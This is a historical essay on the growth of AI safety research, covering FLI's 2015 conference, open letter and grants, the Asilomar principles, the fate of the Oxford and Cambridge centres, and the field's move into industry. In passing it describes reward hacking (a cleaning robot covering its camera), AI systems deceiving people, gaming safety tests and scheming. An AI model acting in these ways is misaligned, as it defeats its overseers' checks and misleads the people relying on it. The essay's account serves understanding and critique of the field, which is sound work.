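The conference ran from Friday 2 January to the following Monday. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee of eleven people, all of whom worked in AI except Tegmark, a physicist, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The committee included the three founders of DeepMind, which Google had recently bought, as well as Stuart Russell and his textbook's co-author, Peter Norvig. Researchers who might have ignored an invitation from a physicist had more reason to accept one backed by this committee. FLI's founders and volunteers made the local arrangements, while Jaan Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided funding and organisational support.

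FLI kept journalists out of its meeting and promised that nobody would share a guest's remarks without permission. Press reports on CSER had used pictures from the *Terminator* films, so researchers might well have stayed away from a public meeting on the dangers of AI.

The caption to the group photograph lists 79 people. They include Ilya Sutskever of Google and Richard Sutton, an authority on machines that learn by trial and error, as well as Nick Bostrom, Huw Price, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Musk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio are not listed in the caption or the programme. They were the best-known researchers in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which was then transforming AI. All three later signed the open letter.

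The organisers gave extinction only a small part of the programme. Saturday morning's overview had one talk each on law, economics, the prospects for human-level AI and the long-term future of intelligence. The afternoon session was about jobs and incomes. On Sunday morning Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and others discussed whether and when anyone would build human-level AI, and the organisers told them in the programme to leave the question of machines' goals until the afternoon. Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman then spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The last session dealt with law and ethics, including who should pay when a driverless car kills someone. Guests who did not believe in an intelligence explosion could say so in the session on it, and had plenty to discuss in the others.

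Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, sent staff to the conference. They thought it had attracted eminent people with no record of interest in AI safety, and had led many of them to take the issue more seriously. This assessment comes from a sympathetic funder's explanation of why it wanted to give FLI money, and nobody seems to have asked the guests for their opinions before and after the conference.

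Some guests had needed no persuading. Selman and another committee member, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, had led the 2008 panel on AI's long-term future. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, treats the conference as a landmark in AI researchers' own efforts to influence how people develop the technology. Belfield, who worked at CSER, defines the AI community to include campaigners and non-profit staff, so FLI's founders count as members. If the term covers only people who build AI, the initiative came largely from outsiders, who found willing partners in the field.

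### What the open letter asked for

The letter grew out of the conference. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the letter and an attached document on research priorities reflected many of the views guests had expressed there. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported on 11 January that more than 70 people had signed, including the centre's three founders.

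The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is short and mostly optimistic. It describes recent successes in speech recognition, image classification and driverless cars. It explains that even small improvements are now worth large sums, which attracts more investment, and suggests that AI might help to end disease and poverty. It then recommends "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

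The letter did not contain the words "risk", "danger", "safety" or "extinction", and came closest to a warning with the phrase "potential pitfalls". But it called on AI researchers, who had mostly developed techniques without regard to their purpose, to study how to make the results good for society. It also claimed that they could start at once. A reader could accept all of this without believing that AI might kill everyone.

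The number of signatures on the letter kept growing, though accounts often give it as 8,000. When the AAAI's magazine printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor counted nearly 7,000. FLI's page has "over 8,000" in the text and 11,251 on its counter. Not all the signatories were AI researchers, and the prominent ones include Hawking, Martin Rees, a co-founder of Apple and several investors. The Future of Life Institute (2016) says it confirms email addresses, filters out duplicates and has someone review each name. These checks should remove most fake signatures, but they don't show whether a signatory is an expert.

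The signatories included Tom Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, as well as Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Hassabis and Norvig. Critics had called Hawking and Musk ignorant of AI, but few people could have said that of these leaders of the field.

But even these signatures are weak evidence that researchers feared extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers worry about extinction, and that 90% of those 100 would sign such a mild letter, as would 80% of the rest. Then 90 worried researchers and 720 others sign, so only 11% of the signatories are worried, barely more than the 10% in the whole group. LeCun, for example, signed without sharing that fear. He thought it too early to study how to control a superintelligent machine, and the letter did not commit him to doing so.

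The attached document gives some support to the stronger reading, because it called for research on systems that surpass people at most mental tasks. Anyone who read it knew that some of the organisers were thinking far ahead. But the letter presented the document as a set of examples, so a signatory did not have to agree with every item.

Others soon described the letter in stronger terms than its own. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes Musk's reason for his gift: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". FLI cited the letter at the start of its call for research proposals, then warned that creating human-level or superhuman AI might be the last event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The people who signed the letter had not endorsed that warning, which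 used almost the same words as Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek had used in *The Independent* the previous May.

The signatures are good evidence that many AI researchers considered the beneficial use of AI a proper subject for their field. They are weak evidence that those researchers thought the same of existential risk, and even weaker evidence that they believed the risk was high. The letter's vague wording probably helped the organisers, because both Yudkowsky and LeCun could sign it.

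### How FLI gave away Musk's money

Musk, also a CSER adviser, announced the gift on 15 January. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015) explained that most of the money would go to technical work on AI, and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. Applications opened a week later, according to Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015), which went to FLI's supporters. Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a large society of computer scientists, posted the call on its website, where many people with no connection to FLI would have seen it.

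The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) excluded projects whose purpose was to make AI more capable. It gave priority to research that would still matter if AI came to far exceed its current abilities. This could include work on present-day problems if the solutions were likely to be first steps towards long-term solutions. The institute expected to spend about half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on education and on law, ethics and economics.

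Applicants first sent a short proposal, due on 1 March. About 300 teams applied, asking for about $100 million in total. The Future of Life Institute (2015) reported that expert reviewers had selected roughly the strongest quarter, and these teams had until 17 May to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a research centre. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in confidence, as they would for a government funder, and a panel of scientists met in late June to choose the winners. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners, about one in eight applicants.

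Sources disagree about how much the winners received. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had set aside $6 million of Musk's gift for this round. Open Philanthropy thought that good proposals would go unfunded and added $1,186,000, bringing the total available to almost $7.2 million. In July 2015 FLI said it planned to award "about $7 million". FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, published after the programme had ended, puts the amount awarded at $6.5 million. FLI doesn't explain the difference, but the lower figure is probably right, because it describes the completed programme, while the higher one was a plan for grants lasting up to three years. Reports that the 37 teams shared Musk's full $10 million are wrong, since FLI kept $4 million of it for later work.

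Musk gave his money on the condition that FLI spread it evenly over three years, at $2 million a year. One-year projects could use only the first year's money, so funding many of them would have left part of the budget unspent. Open Philanthropy's contribution eased this problem, and its staff helped some teams spread their costs over a longer period.

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the winners but critical of the process. FLI was run by volunteers on a tight schedule, and some applicants couldn't tell what research was eligible. FLI also told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants wondered whether a grant that small was worth a long proposal, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning, then the fastest-advancing part of AI,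 was under-represented among the winners.

### What the grants paid for

The largest award went to people already committed to the subject. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reported that FLI had earmarked $1.5 million for a centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) named the partners as FHI and CSER, and predicted that the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human machines. CSER had helped pay for the Puerto Rico conference and shared a founder with FLI, so this grant mostly strengthened an existing network. Based on the announced total, the other 36 winners received an average of about $150,000.

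Many of those winners were established AI researchers. Dietterich proposed to study how a learning system can detect that it is failing in a situation its designers never anticipated. He called these situations "unknown unknowns" and contrasted them with chess, where a program has all the relevant information about its world. Manuela Veloso, a former AAAI president at Carnegie Mellon University, planned to make AI systems explain their decisions to people. Both problems matter for ordinary robots, regardless of one's views on superintelligence.

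A grantee did not have to share Musk's fears. One grant funded a summit in Washington on AI and the future of work, whose organisers wanted to replace what they called the "typically-alarmist and over-the-top accounts" in the media. FLI also funded researchers who disagreed with each other. Some planned to use mathematical proofs to study whether a machine that rewrites itself would remain safe. A team at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, argued that such proofs rest on unrealistic assumptions and so prove very little. It proposed letting a machine make small, reversible changes to itself and keeping only those that worked well in practice.

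Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) provides the best evidence of what the grants achieved. By FLI's count, the programme had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. These figures measure activity, and the second includes workshops that grantees may only have attended. One clearer result was a workshop at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who had been in Puerto Rico, organised it with money from the programme. The workshop presented the subject to researchers who would never have gone to an event on existential risk.

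Daniel Dewey, who wrote part of the assessment, judged that 13 of the 37 projects were especially promising or likely to help the field grow. Eight other grants had gone to people or groups within effective altruism who would probably have done similar work anyway. Dewey had little confidence in these judgements, and he was assessing a programme he had helped FLI run before he joined Open Philanthropy. He and his colleagues had also become more worried that some academics described their existing research as safety work to get a grant.

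The letter may have had a larger effect than the grants by influencing the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research. Open Philanthropy understood that an NSF official had contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and that Russell had then argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. In January 2015 FLI had told applicants that a project suited to its programme would usually be a poor candidate for NSF money. Two years later that distinction was less clear. Russell's standing as an AI researcher helped more here than a celebrity's could have, since the official was looking for an expert.

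### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described the subject in terms their colleagues already used. The lead author, Dario Amodei, was then at Google and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He had advised Open Philanthropy on FLI's grants and sat on the panel that chose them. The co-authors included Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, another guest at Puerto Rico who had won one of the grants.

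Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the paper with turning philosophical worries into a technical research agenda. It sets out five problems, which are easiest to understand by imagining a robot that cleans an office:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, and nobody told it that vases matter.
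- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no dirt, so it covers its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** Its owner can't check every action, so it has to learn good behaviour from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration.** It needs to try out new ways of cleaning, but must not learn about electricity by pushing a wet mop into a socket.
- **Distributional shift.** After training in an office, it goes to work in a factory, where its old habits may be dangerous.

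Roytburg and Miller connect these problems to older fears. The broken vase is a small version of Bostrom's machine that destroys humanity while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal. Reward hacking resembles Yudkowsky's scenarios of machines that deceive people to achieve their goals, and scalable oversight resembles the problem of supervising a machine smarter than its supervisors. Researchers can work on these problems without accepting any of the comparisons. The faults can occur in existing systems, so researchers can build an example, try a remedy and publish the result.

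FLI had already tried something similar in its call for proposals, which divided the computing problems into verification, validity, security and control. Verification is the question "Did I build the system right?", and validity is the question "Did I build the right system?" Both terms come from software engineering, where people normally write down what a program should do before building it. A machine-learning system learns much of its behaviour from data or rewards, and *Concrete Problems* dealt with what can go wrong in that process.

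This approach let people study the subject without risking their reputations, as Price had wanted Cambridge's name to do, but it replaced the large problem with smaller ones. A method that stops a robot from breaking vases may fail on a system that understands the test and can plan around it, so success on a small problem is only limited evidence about the large one. Some critics call it "safetywashing" to treat good results on such tests as proof that a system shares human values.

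*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) reported that workshops and panels on AI safety had become a regular part of the large AI conferences. It still described the field as a "nascent research community" without its own conference. Price had expected CSER's researchers to publish in the journals of their home fields, and AI safety researchers were similarly presenting their work at the main AI conferences.

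### The Asilomar principles

FLI held a sequel to the Puerto Rico meeting at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2017) reported that all three CSER founders gave talks or appeared on panels. This time FLI wanted the guests to agree on how people should develop AI, as well as on what to study. It drew up a list of principles and kept the 23 that at least 90% of the participants supported.

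The high threshold for approval favoured statements that hardly anyone objected to, much as the wording of the 2015 letter had. But one principle named existential risks, which the letter had not, and called for efforts to plan for and reduce them in proportion to their expected impact. A sceptic who put the probability close to zero could support this principle and conclude that almost no effort was needed. Even so, leading AI researchers had now signed a text that treated human extinction as a possible subject for planning.

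The vote measured agreement only among people the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had invited. In its history, FLI describes them as researchers from universities and industry and "thought leaders in economics, law, ethics, and philosophy". That description does not mention government officials, who would have to turn any principles into rules, or groups representing the people most exposed to AI's effects.

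Belfield reports that several thousand AI researchers signed the Asilomar principles, and that other groups issued more than a dozen further sets. FLI calls its set one of the earliest and most influential. It was early, but its influence is harder to establish because companies and governments had other reasons to publish principles as AI spread. California's legislature unanimously endorsed the Asilomar principles in August 2018.

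Belfield also lists new organisations from these years, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and OpenAI, which Musk and Sutskever helped to found in December 2015, eleven months after both attended the Puerto Rico conference. The conference can't explain everything on Belfield's list, however, because researchers concerned with fairness in machine learning had formed their own group a month before it, in December 2014.

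### Was it too early?

Many AI researchers shared LeCun's doubt that anyone could usefully study how to control machines that did not yet exist. Several of FLI's grantees tried to answer this doubt. MIRI compared its project to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 described a multistage rocket and derived the equation for a rocket's motion, decades before anyone could reach space. MIRI proposed to build similarly simple models of advanced AI, including one of a "corrigible" system, which would have no incentive to stop its programmers from correcting its goals.

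The comparison shows that early theory can sometimes be useful. But Tsiolkovsky could rely on Newton's laws to derive his equation, which relates any rocket's gain in speed to its exhaust speed and the share of its mass that is fuel. Nobody had comparable laws for intelligent machines. MIRI was hoping to find some, so it could not assume in its proposal that they existed.

Another grantee accepted much of the objection that it was too early for such work. According to the project's summary, superintelligent systems are probably many years away, and engineers will probably not build them with today's designs. Future researchers, who may be more numerous, will also be able to work on distant problems, whereas work on near-term dangers has to happen soon or not at all. On the other hand, people tend to neglect questions whose answers are far off. The project aimed to estimate how much money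 should go to each kind of work. This response is more useful than an analogy because it treats the objection as a question of how to divide a budget, though the answer still depends on guesses about when such machines will arrive.

Open Philanthropy said it could not predict which lines of research would matter, and gave this as a reason for funding many different ones. It also saw some risk that attention to AI safety would lead to counterproductive regulation, but thought that on balance this kind of work made such regulation less likely.

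Other researchers complained that the field was worrying about the wrong people. Andrus and colleagues, some of whom worked at CHAI, observed that AI safety researchers looked at social consequences mainly where humanity's survival was at stake, a scale of concern unusual in engineering. Critics in AI ethics argue that such work takes money, talent and attention away from people whom biased or carelessly built systems already harm. One reply is that safety and ethics researchers often need the same tools, such as ways to find out why a system made a decision and to help people supervise it.

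AI safety and AI ethics researchers have mostly worked apart. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as about both. They sorted the papers using keywords and a language model, so the exact numbers depend on their choice of terms. Among authors with at least two of these papers, they found that more than four-fifths of collaborations were between members of the same group.

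## Which other university centres followed, and which lasted?

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at Cambridge and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, both opened in 2016, the year after FLI's Puerto Rico conference, and studied only AI. They joined CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which was about to enter its best-funded years. FHI closed in April 2024, and the other three have outlasted it.

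| Centre | Year | Host | Founders | First large grant | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 2005 | Faculty of Philosophy, Oxford | Nick Bostrom | £1.3 million in all from James Martin, 2006–2012 | Closed 16 April 2024 |
| CSER | 2012 | Cambridge: first CRASSH, then the Institute for Technology and Humanity | Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn | $2.7 million from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, 2015 | Open in 2026 |
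| CFI | 2016 | Cambridge, with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley as partners | Price, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | 10 million, presumably pounds, from the Leverhulme Trust | Open in 2026 |
| CHAI | 2016 | Computer science, Berkeley | Stuart Russell | Open Philanthropy, 2016 | Open in 2025 |

### A Cambridge centre for AI

CFI grew out of CSER. OpenMind's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a short biography of CSER's executive director, calls him a co-developer of the new centre and describes it as a collaboration between the four universities on the opportunities and challenges of AI. Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, dates CFI to 2016 in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, and cites FHI's announcement of a 10 million grant for the centre. The figure is presumably in pounds, since the funder was a British trust, which would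 make the grant several times what the Templeton foundation had given CSER.

Two public funders turned CSER down in 2013. Three years later the Leverhulme Trust, which supports research in most academic subjects, was paying for CFI, a large centre that CSER's staff had helped to design. CFI studied artificial intelligence rather than human extinction in general. AI already existed and companies were spending heavily on it, so a funder could support the centre without having any opinion about existential risk.

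CFI's subject covered both the present effects of AI, such as biased hiring programs, and possible long-term ones, such as a machine that nobody can control. The Institute for Technology and Humanity, the Cambridge body that now houses both centres, defines CFI's subject as "the nature, ethics and impact" of AI. Researchers on AI ethics and AI safety could therefore work at the same centre, though in the wider field the two groups stayed largely separate.

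### CHAI and computer science

Stuart Russell was already the AI researcher the field's supporters cited most readily. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news site Transformer, describes him as one of a handful of established academics who brought "alignment" to mainstream machine-learning researchers. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values, and "human-compatible" in CHAI's name expresses the same aim.

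Russell's department gave CHAI an advantage over FHI. FHI belonged to a philosophy faculty, and Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to appoint senior staff there from any other discipline. At Berkeley, computer scientists could supervise a thesis on how a machine learns what people want, and referees at the big AI conferences could judge the resulting papers. A student who later lost interest in existential risk would still have a doctorate in computer science, which was a safer qualification than one combining philosophy, economics and forecasting.

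Many academics remained suspicious of the subject even after it had a place in a computer science department. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" with plenty of students. The article links the change to the spread of the idea that AI could transform society. CHAI may have helped, but it was only one of many influences on that spread.

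### How FHI grew

FHI began as a three-year project with money from James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur turned futurist and philanthropist. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history, and FHI got a small part of it. Staff used to say that the university had seated Bostrom next to Martin at a donor dinner.

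For its first few years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they could not always choose their subjects. A European Union project paid them from 2006 to 2008 to study the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory. They produced the promised papers and spent the remaining time on the questions they cared about. Sandberg counts 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007, and concedes that some of this work served mainly to satisfy grant requirements. As late as 2013 FHI took on a three-year project for the reinsurance company Amlin, which wanted to know whether insurers relying on the same catastrophe models might all fail together. Amlin paid £0.9 million, about a fifth of FHI's income before 2016.

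AI became the institute's main subject partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest. FHI hired its first two technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012, and the book appeared in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. Its success attracted funders who wanted this kind of research. The European Research Council, which had rejected the joint bid with Cambridge in 2013, gave FHI 2 million euros to study decisions under extreme uncertainty. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about ten times Martin's original funding, and the donation behind it was then the largest in the philosophy faculty's history.

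FHI used the money to work on more subjects. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, arrived in 2017 to start a programme on AI governance, meaning how governments and companies should control the development and use of AI. It became FHI's largest team. Another group studied engineered diseases, and a third studied how to value future populations. In 2018 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, set up a Research Scholars Programme that gave promising young people two years to learn the field. Over these years, eight FHI researchers were invited to present their work to the British parliament. FHI was largest just before the pandemic, when it had about 40 staff.

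Most of these people had contracts for two or three years. Sandberg explains that Oxford could hardly ever dismiss anyone, so short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual candidates and let go of those who didn't fit. By his estimate, only about 30% were offered an extension. This worked while FHI could keep hiring, but it made the institute unusually vulnerable to a hiring freeze. If 40 people were on contracts of up to three years, a 30% extension rate with no new hires would leave 12 after three years.

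### The freeze of 2020

In 2020 the philosophy faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. Ough reports that the faculty sometimes made exceptions after negotiation, but the institute soon began to shrink. Dafoe's AI governance team left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Cotton-Barratt resigned that August. By June 2022 FHI had only as many staff as in 2017, before Open Philanthropy's largest grant arrived. Much of that grant was never spent.

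The parties have given very different accounts of the cause. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". FHI's staff invented a unit of administrative effort, the "Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led a project at FHI to forecast the spread of Covid-19, told Ough that a philanthropist had offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world. The university could not easily accept the money, in part because the project would have hired outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

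Other people blamed FHI. Staff used Gmail when the university required Outlook, and they travelled without completing risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. These were minor problems, but Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI before he managed CSER, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership in his resignation letter but told him that he delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Cotton-Barratt did not send the letter to the faculty, but it got there, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff say was badly received.

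Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, gave a more general explanation. He said Oxford philosophers judged work by peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI's "currency was cool ideas that could improve the world". When FHI had little money, it had to publish work that academics recognised. Unrestricted grants strengthened FHI but removed that pressure, so it became less like its hosts. By then it employed far more people from other disciplines than philosophers, but philosophers had to approve and administer their appointments.

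Most of this evidence comes from FHI's former staff. The faculty's chair, Chris Timpson, declined Ough's request for an interview, and the university answered his detailed questions with a short general statement. But the staff's criticisms of FHI itself are hard to dismiss as excuses. Sandberg admits that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" and kept too informal a structure as it grew. The faculty was also not hostile to every institute that asked large questions about the future. The Global Priorities Institute, which Ough describes as less eccentric than FHI and easier for academics to understand, was still open there in November 2024.

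### Bostrom's email and the end

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent in 1996 to the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list. In a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and that he thought this was true. He had also used a racial slur to describe how most people would hear such a sentence. Émile Torres, who co-wrote *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* and was a former longtermist turned critic, had found the email, and Bostrom wanted to release it first.

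In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the email "disgusting" and said that it did not represent his views in 1996 or since. He attributed some differences in ability to unequal education, nutrition and health care. He did not say whether genes also contributed to differences between groups, explaining that the question was outside his expertise and that he would leave it to others. Some FHI staff disliked the apology, and one former member called it "insensitive". Torres and other critics saw the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, printed a statement in which the philosophy faculty's board rejected "both the views themselves and the abhorrent language" of the email.

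The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he went back to work. Bostrom later asked whether the email had contributed to FHI's closure. By his account, the university said it had not, and that the real reason was the university's lack of capacity to manage the institute.

The freeze began more than two years before anyone outside the old mailing list was discussing the email, so the email cannot have caused it. FHI had already lost its largest team and many of its junior researchers. But the suspension probably made a rescue less likely. Bostrom was forbidden to contact his colleagues for about seven months, and when they asked the university about FHI's future, it said this was a matter for Bostrom, as director. Sandberg's account of the final years omits the episode and so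 makes the bureaucracy look like a more complete explanation than it was.

Over this period senior staff considered appointing a chief executive, moving FHI into one of Oxford's colleges or the physics department, and leaving the university. They hesitated to leave because they valued the connection with Oxford. In a 2018 poem, which Sandberg reprints, Bostrom had written that such an institute should be at Oxford because its oddities were "shielded from ridicule" in a place where people still wore academic gowns. Dafoe's team had left Oxford in 2021 and was doing well outside it.

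The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, according to the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned in March 2024 that FHI was closing when a university IT worker came to collect his computer. The institute shut on 16 April. Oxford said it regularly considered "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and acknowledged FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field". It gave no more specific reason in public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the paperwork, the quarrels or the scandal influenced its decision.

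### CSER after 2016

CSER survived the end of its Templeton grant in 2018 but had to keep looking for money. By June 2022 it had received more than $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave much more. In *University of Cambridge*, FLI's summary of a $1 million grant, CSER says that FLI's earlier support paid for a director's post for five years and that it could not otherwise have recruited anyone of the same calibre.

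That director was Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University who had run a research programme there on planetary threats such as nuclear war and pandemics. CSER (2023) announced that he would start in July 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been interim director, stayed to work on AI governance and safety. By November 2024, less than a year and a half into the five-year post, Connelly was leaving to become a vice dean at Columbia, in charge of its work on AI. The association with existential risk had not harmed his career, at least, though a young scholar might still have feared such harm ten years earlier.

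*Director (Fixed term)* (2024), CSER's advertisement for his successor, offered the post for one year at first, which would give the centre time to make the case for a permanent one. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war, climate change and the effects of AI on government, joined from the University of Helsinki in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. She was still director in May 2026, when Cambridge announced that the centre was helping to launch an open course on nuclear weapons.

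Cambridge had meanwhile given CSER a more settled place in the university. In November 2023 CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI became the founding members of the Institute for Technology and Humanity. CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) names Stephen Cave as the institute's director. CSER, which had started as a guest of a centre for the arts and humanities, now belonged to an institute whose main subject was close to its own.

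It has also begun to teach. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, a job advertisement with a February 2026 deadline, describes a new master's degree in that subject and says it will "credential new cohorts of researchers and practitioners". A degree brings a university students and fees, and a course with students on it is harder to close than a research project whose grant has run out. FHI had kept its staff free from teaching so that they could think without interruption, so few people elsewhere in Oxford depended on them. Even so, Cambridge initially had money for only three years of the assistant professor's post.

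Another post at CSER works on Evidence Exchange, a programme to give civil servants and the public better access to research. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, pays for it. According to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026), the programme will involve universities and research organisations from across the country. The advertisement's outline of the programme does not mention extinction. FHI's early work on human enhancement and insurance had likewise paid for staff who also wanted to study larger dangers. Such a grant also strengthens CSER's ties to government and other universities.

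### Why much of the research left universities

While these centres struggled with short contracts, other employers began to hire their researchers. Jan Leike went from FHI to OpenAI, where he was head of alignment, and then to its rival Anthropic. Ough credits him with helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Jess Whittlestone left CSER and CFI to become head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British policy organisation that had previously employed only its founders.

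Technical researchers had strong practical reasons to leave universities. When OpenAI built its first GPT model in 2018, a university could have afforded the handful of graphics processors needed to train one like it. By 2025, according to Transformer, training a leading model took more than 100,000 processors and hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also keep their best models closed, so outsiders may be unable to study how they work. Krueger points out that some company employees have little more access than academics, but researchers still believe they have to be in industry. Pay is also much lower at universities, where a doctoral student in computer science typically gets about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

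Researchers also hurried because they feared the technology they were studying. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI before leading the non-profit Alignment Research Center, says that someone who expects machines to match people within two years will not want to spend that time writing papers. A doctorate can take six years, whereas non-profits such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR, which tests leading models for dangerous abilities, let researchers work quickly without answering to a company's shareholders.

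Governments started to recruit in 2023. Britain created a taskforce on advanced AI models that April and turned it into an AI Safety Institute in November, when the United States also announced one. Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) explains that these bodies mainly test advanced models, for instance to see whether one could help someone make a biological weapon. None of the three had power to regulate. The British institute had dozens of researchers and around £100 million to spend by 2030, more than seven times what had been the largest grant in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The American one had about a dozen staff and $10 million.

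A government institute can offer a safety researcher direct contact with ministers and early access to companies' models, which a university can't. But its job is narrower, and its researchers are unlikely to get two years to decide which questions are important, as FHI's research scholars did. Araujo and colleagues report that critics think the institutes may neglect problems such as bias, repeat the work of existing standards bodies, and become too close to the companies they test.

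Most of the people who left worked on AI. CSER still employs specialists in other risks, and researchers on volcanoes or food supplies have no equivalent of OpenAI to join. As a result, research on AI risk, the best-known part of the field, now takes place largely outside the university centres that helped to publicise it.

### What researchers lost by leaving

The article in Transformer is the fullest account of the drawbacks. It describes "insularity", the tendency of AI safety researchers to work, publish and socialise mainly with one another. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also supports much of the field, so the article's criticism of that funder's circle can't easily be dismissed as hostility from outsiders.

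Researchers at AI companies have lost some of their freedom to publish, whereas a professor at Cambridge or Berkeley doesn't need an employer's permission to publish unfavourable findings. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who examined papers for anything unflattering. Most of their comments concerned appearances, and he thought people avoided projects they did not expect to get through review. Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about the future benefits of AI faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers.

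Non-profits avoid that pressure but often rely on a small group of donors, and many of their staff know each other well, so a mistaken idea can spread without anyone outside the group checking it. The article's example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network produces its answers by examining its internal parts. Academics who study language models complain that newcomers to this work ignore their conferences and sometimes "rediscover" published methods. Another group of researchers compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, to research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped that their animals could talk read too much into what the animals did. These critics want stronger evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

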